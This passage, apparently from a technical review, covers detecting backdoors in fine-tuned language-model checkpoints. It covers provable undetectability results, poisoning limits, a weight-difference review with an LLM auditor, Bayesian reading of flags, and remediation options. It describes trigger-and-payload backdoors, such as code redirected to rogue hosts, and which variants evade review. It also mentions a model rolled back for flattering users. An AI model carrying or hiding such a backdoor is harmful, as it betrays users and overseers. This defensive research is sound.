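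where w is the original weights and τ is the noise level. Lists without a hidden direction would produce the harmless copy, and lists with one would produce the backdoored classifier. The detector's verdict would then solve sparse PCA with the same advantage. If sparse PCA is hard, no such detector exists. The other proofs of computational undetectability follow the same logic, so each depends on a problem that experts believe to be hard but haven't proved to be.

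The theorem shows that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but doesn't give a figure for any specific width. In experiments on nine combinations of network and image set, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The backdoor noticeably reduced the accuracy of some networks. On one standard image set, backdoored copies of the network ResNet-18 classified an average of 78.3 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 86.8 per cent for the harmless noisy copies. Counting correct answers is efficient and would probably have exposed many of these backdoored copies. The difference was much smaller for the vision transformers, at 97.3 per cent for the backdoored copies and 97.5 per cent for the noisy ones.

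*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026) also tries to extend Goldwasser and colleagues' work to modern networks. The original proofs don't carry over to its construction, so it only conjectures that no practical test would detect the backdoor, because an unusually strong direction in a trained network's weights could be an ordinary learned feature.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing can't find

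Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the stronger, statistical result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer reduces n inputs to m outputs with a random matrix that training never changes.
- The later layers can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

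For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If m is a hundredth of n, this is about 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues found a simple test with an advantage of roughly this size, so the bound is nearly exact.

With the backdoor key, an attacker can turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one such pair of inputs. Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but nobody knows where they are. The attacker's advantage is knowing a pair, so examining the network doesn't help. This backdoor is more limited than those in earlier sections. An attacker could use it to make a system treat two different inputs as a match, but not to produce a payload of their choice.

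Bogdanov and colleagues note that in the earlier cosine networks, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives the attacker no extra power.

### What the proofs imply for a changed checkpoint

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist in certain classes of network, but not that a particular changed checkpoint contains one or is likely to. They also limit how much a clean scan can reassure a reviewer. For example, if a detector flags 56 per cent of backdoored models and 44 per cent of clean ones, an advantage of 0.12, a clean result lowers a 10 per cent chance of a backdoor only to about 8 per cent.

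The theorems limit trigger recovery too. Khilar points out that any method that recovers triggers also detects backdoors, because a reviewer can test a recovered trigger on the model.

None of the white-box results described so far covers language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Kalavasis and others that does, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It is far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor in the proof must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models don't.

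For language models, experiments in which detectors fail are more direct evidence than the theorems. But the theorems rule out a detector that works on every kind of network. Petrowitsch and colleagues, whose best method found most of the backdoors they planted, also accept that no detector can be complete.

### Backdoors planted through training data

In all these proofs, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers can only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these attackers are much weaker as a result.

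Suppose an attacker trains a model on examples whose target answers depend on whether the input contains a trigger. If training succeeds, the model produces the payload when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise, so it has become a classifier for the trigger. Anyone with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get an equally accurate classifier. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a trigger condition that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. Basing the condition on a secret key doesn't help, because the labels are the model's only source of information about the key.

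Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One trigger condition was that the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised the condition in new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's copies with 85 to 93 per cent. The other condition combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples but scored 50 or 51 per cent on new lists, and the defender's copies also did no better than chance.

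The argument is about reconstructing the trigger condition, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples with and without the trigger. A company that was attacked may find some in its logs, but a reviewer with a new checkpoint usually has none.

Kaneko tried to fill this gap with Piccolo, the trigger-search program from the TrojAI programme. The search proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's answers supplied the labels. When the trigger was one or two strings that all had to appear, this worked as well as knowing the true labels. With three to eight strings it typically took about three times as many examples, and with ten it usually did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Piccolo also searched for inputs that produced a known payload, and a reviewer may not know the payload.

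Kaneko's argument therefore applies if an outsider poisoned an honest supplier's data. It doesn't apply if the supplier is dishonest or someone altered the file on its way to the reviewer, because in both of those cases the attacker can edit the weights directly.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A reviewer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggered input when someone sends one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

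1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

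The result depends on ε and on the complexity of the class from which the attacker picks functions, measured by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is at least c" can label any single number yes or no, but none can label a smaller number yes and a larger one no, so d = 1.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

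max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by a factor that stays between fixed limits. Christiano and colleagues prove that the chance is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never below ½. For d = 1,000, this gives:

| Share of inputs changed (ε) | Best guaranteed chance, at least | Best guaranteed chance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
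| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | about 50% |

When the defender already has the input to be checked, a rarer change is easier to recognise, although it is harder to find with random prompts. The defender only has to predict what the original function would answer on that input. They run the suspect function on random inputs, learn a rule that fits its answers and apply the rule to the input being checked. If the change is rare, the random inputs probably miss it, so the rule reflects the original function. If the class of functions is simple, there are few ways to fit the answers, so the prediction is reliable. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

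For large neural networks, the guarantee is very weak. If d were 10 billion, the lower bound would exceed 50 per cent only for changes that affect fewer than about 3 in a trillion inputs. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no computationally efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker who can use any circuit of moderate size. Decision trees are an exception when all inputs are equally likely, because the defender can check whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch.

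The game also favours the defender by picking the trigger at random, whereas real attackers choose their own.

### What a trusted version adds

A reviewer can notice that a file has changed even when these proofs apply. The proofs compare a backdoored model with an honest alternative, and both would fail a hash check against the trusted version. Subtracting the trusted weights shows which weights changed and by how much, but not necessarily what the change does.

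In Choudhary and colleagues' setting, the reviewer may know the original weights exactly. Subtracting them leaves either pure noise or noise with a hidden direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem again, so knowing the original weights doesn't help. But fine-tuning and quantization don't normally add independent random noise to the weights of a few units, so a reviewer could reject the file without knowing whether the noise hides anything. An attacker can make this harder by fine-tuning the model honestly before adding the noise and the backdoor. The reviewer then no longer knows what the weights were before the noise, and the theorem still applies because it allows any fixed starting weights.

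A trusted version helps more with the networks of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues, where the backdoor is in random weights that training never changes. If the supplier claims to have fine-tuned the trusted version, those weights should be identical in both models, and comparing hashes of that layer will show whether they are. The supplier could avoid this check only by claiming to have trained a new model from scratch.

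The trusted version would also make Christiano and colleagues' game easy, because the defender could run each input on both models and flag any disagreement. But this requires running the trusted version on every request, which defeats the purpose of a smaller, quantized copy. After an honest fine-tune, the models will also disagree on many harmless inputs. If the supplier claims only to have converted the model, exact re-derivation is better because it can rule out an edit without anyone having to detect one.

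## Deciding whether the change is harmful and what to do with the checkpoint

Since most fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, the reviewer has to compare the change with what the team asked for. Whether the change is harmful also depends on the setting. Egler and colleagues counted a model fine-tuned on insecure code as benign because the examples were for teaching, but they accept that an attacker could use the model as a source of exploits.

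### Writing down the intended change

Bulut built a review method around a written statement of the intended change, called a brief. In the main brief, a team asks for a model that writes better code for web requests, with no other changes. The team also specifies that the model must not change which hosts (the servers named in web addresses) the requests go to or add requests of its own.

That last part helps the reviewer because it names the changes that would matter most for security. Bulut warns that it also points the reviewer towards the kind of change the study's main backdoor makes, so a vaguer brief might give worse results.

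The team should write its own brief before the checkpoint arrives. Bulut assumes the brief is correct, so a dishonest supplier who wrote it could list the malicious change as intended, and the change would pass review.

### Turning the weight difference into a page of text

Bulut tested the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, after fine-tuning it to write code. The trigger of the main backdoor is a project name, such as "the Beech trial". When the prompt contains the name, the model writes code that contacts a host ending in .invalid instead of the .test host given in the task. Nobody can register hosts with either ending, so the experiment put no real server at risk. Bulut kept a backdoored model only if its attack success rate was at least 95 per cent and the redirect appeared on at most 2 per cent of other prompts. Of 48 models, 47 passed.

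A script compares the suspect with the trusted version without running any text through them. It takes the stored vector e for a token, passes it through the last feed-forward block of each model, and scores the difference against the whole vocabulary:

scores = E·(f₁(e) − f₀(e)),

where f₀ and f₁ are the blocks in the trusted version and the suspect, and E holds one (rescaled) vector per token. The script expresses the scores in standard deviations from their mean and lists the five highest tokens.

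In one backdoored model, "invalid" ranked first in the row for "test", 9.0 standard deviations above the mean, followed by four other forms of the word. None of 22 clean reference fine-tunes had "invalid" among the top five in that row. Every host in the example tasks ends in "test", so a reader can guess that the model sometimes writes .invalid instead.

The finished page has 40 rows of this kind and another 40 that list tokens lying along the main directions of ΔW in every layer. Most rows are noise, and a reader can recognise the redirect only from which word's score has risen and where, not from the size of the effect. The score of "invalid" was 9.9 standard deviations above its average in the reference fine-tunes, which is within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top rows of clean fine-tunes.

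GPT-6 Astra then reads the brief, six example coding tasks and the page. It reports up to three changes and gives the probability, from 0 to 100, that the fine-tune does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. Bulut flags anything above 50. For the page described above, Astra reported that .invalid had replaced .test in the host and gave a probability of 93. When Bulut changed the brief to allow this redirect, Astra reported the same change but gave a probability of 5.

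### How well the review worked

| What Astra reviewed | Flags |
|---|---|
| Backdoored models, brief forbids any redirect | 40 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, brief allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, brief allows a redirect to a different domain | 42 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, without the rows that show the redirect | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, without the same number of other rows | 41 of 47 |
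| Clean models | 7 of 320 |
| Clean models, brief allows a redirect | 6 of 320 |
| Models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable | 0 of 16 |

The true positive rate is 85 per cent. The false positive rate is 2.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 4.07 per cent. Astra described the redirect correctly in all 40 models it flagged. The first two rows of the table matter most for judging intent, because they have identical weights and differ only in the brief.

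The experiments with missing rows show that the verdict depended on the relevant evidence. When Bulut gave Astra no page at all, it answered 50 in all 20 reviews.

Another control doesn't show whether Astra could tell a harmless appearance of .invalid from a hidden rule, because the clean models rarely produced the word. Bulut trained these models on answers that contained .invalid as often as the backdoored models' training answers did, but only where the task asked for it. Astra flagged 5 of 640, but Bulut found the word on only 2 of 736 pages from such models.

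Most of Astra's success comes from the information on the page. A short script that looks for an unexpected new word in a host or path also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the main comparisons, Astra's lead over the script was not statistically significant. Astra does have an advantage over the script in that it can read a brief in ordinary language and give reasons that a person can check.

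### Where the review failed

Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only the attention blocks, so the half of the page that comes from the last feed-forward block was empty.

The kind of backdoor mattered as much. Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected to another new destination and 11 of 16 that redirected to a look-alike domain, but only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. It also flagged fewer models when backdoor examples made up less of the training data, with 15 of 16 flagged at 22 per cent and 11 of 16 at 4 per cent.

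Because Bulut had designed the page around the redirect, the study also included hidden rules proposed by another language model. Astra flagged 2 of the 16 harmful models with these rules, both of which added a callback address to web requests. It missed all eight models that disabled an error check. Bulut considers 16 models too few for a conclusion, but the result gives no reason to expect the method to work on backdoors it wasn't designed for.

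Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try to keep words that would reveal the change off the page. Because the supplier controls the weights that determine the page's contents, it might also be able to add words that mislead the language model reading it.

### A cheaper comparison that runs both models

The same study includes a behavioural test that found more. The test runs both models on the six example tasks, each followed by its correct answer. This takes twelve forward passes (single runs through a model) and generates no text. At every position in the answers, a script records the tokens that the suspect model makes at least twice as likely as the trusted version. The script raises any probability below 1 in 10,000 to that value, and keeps a result only if it recurs in at least three tasks.

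With this list instead of the weight page, Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, up from 0. It also flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, up from 40, though that improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). It flagged 1 of 160 clean models in the main group and 1 of 48 clean adapters.

The comparison can work even though none of the example tasks contained a trigger, because training that plants a payload may also make it slightly more likely on ordinary prompts. Suppose the probability of "invalid" at the end of a host name rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who reads 100 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the wrong host, but comparing the probabilities directly shows the tenfold increase.

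In experiments, backdoors rarely showed up in text sampled without their trigger. *TARE* (2026) describes a model with an attack success rate of 1.00 and 1,000 planted payloads, none of which appeared in 100,000 texts written without a trigger. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), 59 of 75 backdoored models never produced their payload on 1,000 ordinary prompts, and the other 16 produced it at most five times each.

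The choice of text matters when comparing probabilities. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) take 1,000 pieces of web text, find the 100 tokens whose scores rise most at each of the first 30 positions, and count how often each token appears among them. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold and conceal 52 false beliefs about how automatic graders score answers. The method revealed words connected with at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the text was Spanish or multilingual.

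A reviewer should therefore choose example tasks close to the team's real work, including those where a small change would do the most damage. Even then, the comparison fails if the payload's probability doesn't rise on ordinary prompts. Tanveer's edited Phi-2 barely differed from the original on such prompts, and an attacker can train a model to match the trusted version there. Bulut's backdoors came from ordinary poisoned training data, with no attempt to evade this comparison.

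### What a flag or a pass means

A detection rate is the chance of a flag given a backdoor. The reviewer needs the chance of a backdoor given a flag, which also depends on how common backdoors are among the checkpoints under review. Let π be the share with a backdoor (the prior), t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

chance after a flag = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

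chance after a pass = π(1 − t) / (π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

If 1 per cent of 100,000 fine-tunes had a backdoor, a review with Bulut's rates for the weight page would flag 850 of the 1,000 backdoored models and 2,178 of the 99,000 clean ones. Only 28 per cent of the 3,028 flags would be correct. Of the 96,972 models that passed, 150, or 0.15 per cent, would have a backdoor.

| Chance of a backdoor before the review | After a flag | After a pass |
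|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.015% |

Nobody knows the right prior. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700, or about 1.3 per cent, but that figure is not a count of backdoors in weights. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that people testing defences against deception calculate the share of alarms that would be correct under a range of plausible priors. A reviewer can do the same, using a higher range for an anonymous upload than for one from a supplier with a long record.

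The calculation depends on the rates being accurate. If the true false positive rate is at the upper limit of 4.07 per cent, a flag at a prior of 1 per cent means a 17 per cent chance of a backdoor. The rates also hold only for the kind of backdoor tested. If Astra's detection rate of 2 in 16 on unfamiliar kinds is closer to the truth, the chance is 5.4 per cent after a flag and 0.90 per cent after a pass, so a pass barely lowers it from the prior of 1 per cent.

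A threshold may also be based on very few clean models. In Khilar's tests on Qwen, a single clean model set the threshold for a flag, and the weakest backdoored model scored 1.34 times that threshold.

Reviewers should also convert a scanner's labels into probabilities. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". At those rates, a "suspicious" label lowers a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor to 0.2 per cent. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same models, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

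Two tests give stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent. With Bulut's rates, one flag raises a 1 per cent prior to about 28 per cent, and a second, independent flag would raise it to 94 per cent. But when Bulut had Astra review 31 pages a second time, every verdict was the same. A second flag from the same page therefore adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 28 per cent.

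Two tests can also miss the same backdoor. If each misses 15 per cent of backdoors and their misses are independent, only about 2 per cent will escape both. Between them, the weight page and the output comparison caught all 47 of Bulut's redirects. But all 47 came from the same kind of training, and both tests look for words that have become more likely in the example answers. A backdoor that acts only in tasks the examples don't cover could escape both.

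### Which checks to run, by access

A reviewer who has only API access should first compare the model's outputs with saved results from the trusted version, using log-probabilities if the service returns them. They should then send prompts from the team's own work and harmful requests, and compare the answers in pairs. They should search for a trigger last, because this rarely succeeds. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, researchers repeatedly fed each of six backdoored models its own answers as new user messages. They found between zero and four of the 11 trigger types per model, although 80 per cent of the user messages in the training data contained a trigger. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent also found almost nothing when it could only query the models. A clean result from API tests should therefore barely lower the reviewer's estimate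 of the probability of a hidden backdoor.

**If the reviewer has the weights but no trusted version**, the best use of time is to find one. A lineage test can identify the likely base model, which the reviewer can then download from its developer and check against the published hash or signature. Suppliers may not help much. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods, though developers may use them without saying so.

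If the search fails, the reviewer can run scanners that look for fixed payloads or memorised triggers, then have a language model inspect the checkpoint's weights and query it. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports audits in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 looked for edited neurons. Opus called 96 of the 103 unedited checkpoints clean, but also 47 of the 114 edited ones. At those rates, a clean verdict from Opus would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 per cent to only 0.44 per cent. A simple classifier trained on examples of the same attacks used the sizes of neurons' weights to catch 91 per cent of edited checkpoints, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of unedited ones.

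**The weights and a trusted version.** These checks go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Compare the files tensor by tensor, and the templates line by line, to see whether anything changed that the supplier's account leaves out.
2. Run the output comparison on example tasks from the team's own work. Kocher and colleagues recommend their version as one of the first steps in any audit.
3. Make clean reference fine-tunes with the supplier's stated settings, and use them to read the weight difference.
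4. Give both models the same safety and task prompts, and examine the answers that changed by topic.
5. Search for triggers, starting with any words that the earlier steps revealed, and test the candidates on new prompts in both models.

TRACE is a useful addition to the third step if the worry is that a supplier openly trained the model to comply with harmful requests, but it remains a poor test for triggers. Bao and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 even when the suspects' harmful training data came from a different dataset than the references'.

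If the reviewer has **the weights, a trusted version and the conversion recipe**, they should try re-derivation first. If the result matches exactly, they don't need steps 2, 3 and 5 to find an edit, but they still need to run the behavioural tests in step 4. If it matches only approximately, they should continue the procedure as for any other suspect with a trusted version.

### Choosing what to do

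A team can compare the cost of acting with the harm it expects to avoid. If p is the chance of a backdoor, H the damage it would do and C the cost of rejecting the checkpoint, rejection is worthwhile when

p·H > C.

Suppose rejecting a fine-tune would cost £20,000 in lost improvements and a backdoor would cost £1 million. The team should then reject the fine-tune if the probability of a backdoor is above 2 per cent. With Bulut's rates, a flag raises that probability from 1 per cent to 28 per cent, or from 0.1 per cent to 3.7 per cent, so it justifies rejection in both cases. If the worst damage were £100,000, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and a flag at the lower prior would justify more tests but not rejection. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about payments, where more false alarms can be justified for a phone call to confirm a large transfer than for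 blocking routine calls.

A flag that comes with reasons is worth checking before the team decides what to do with the checkpoint. In Bulut's false alarms, Astra mostly reported that an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", had replaced part of a path or host name. The team can ask the supplier about a specific claim like this and test it on both models.

Rejection is only one of several possible responses:

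| Action | Main cost | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the trusted version | The team loses the improvements it wanted | Faults already in the trusted version |
| Demand re-derivation | The supplier has to record and disclose every setting, and the reviewer has to repeat the conversion | Faults in the source, and behaviour that appears only after compression |
| Restrict what the model can do | Engineering work and lost features | Payloads that stay within the permitted actions |
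| Retrain from the trusted version | Data, computing time and a new round of tests | Poisoned examples in the data |
| Accept with monitoring | Constant checking, and staff who can respond | Triggers that the monitor misses |

Restoring the trusted version is the quickest way to remove a doubtful change. Casper and colleagues give the example of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that the new model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model itself. A developer that has released its weights can't recall the copies, so each user has to keep the old file and be ready to switch back.

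Demanding re-derivation makes sense only if the supplier claims to have converted the model. For fine-tuning, the nearest equivalent is a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed a stated training procedure. Casper and colleagues report that such proofs require far too much computation for training runs with billions of weights and trillions of data points. Current research also concentrates on simple claims, such as whether the training data included a particular example.

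Restricting what a model's output can do can prevent harm from a backdoor that nobody has found. Tanveer points out that a model's request to use a tool is only text until the surrounding program acts on it, and the program can refuse. In Bulut's setting, a team could let the machines that run the generated code contact only approved hosts. That would block the redirects, including the one-character changes that Astra missed every time. It would not help against the disabled error check, because that payload contacts no new host.

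If the team still wants the improvement, it should retrain from the trusted version, because nobody can reliably remove a backdoor from the suspect one. Retraining a small model is quick. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 fine-tunes in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about 90 seconds each, though a model with billions of weights would take far longer. The team should check the training data as carefully as the weights, because an outsider may have poisoned it without the supplier's knowledge, and retraining on it would plant the backdoor again. In Bulut's poisoned examples, the host in the answer differs from the one in the task, so a simple script could find them, but someone would need to read the data closely to find subtler examples.

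A team can accept the checkpoint and monitor it if the model has passed its tests and could do only limited damage. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine checks on data and provenance with filters and continuous monitoring while the model runs, rather than rely on any single safeguard. A monitor that tracks the main directions of the weight difference can raise an alarm only when a triggered input arrives. The team therefore has to decide in advance whether an alarm blocks the answer or is only logged, since a person may not see a logged alarm until after the payload has done its damage.
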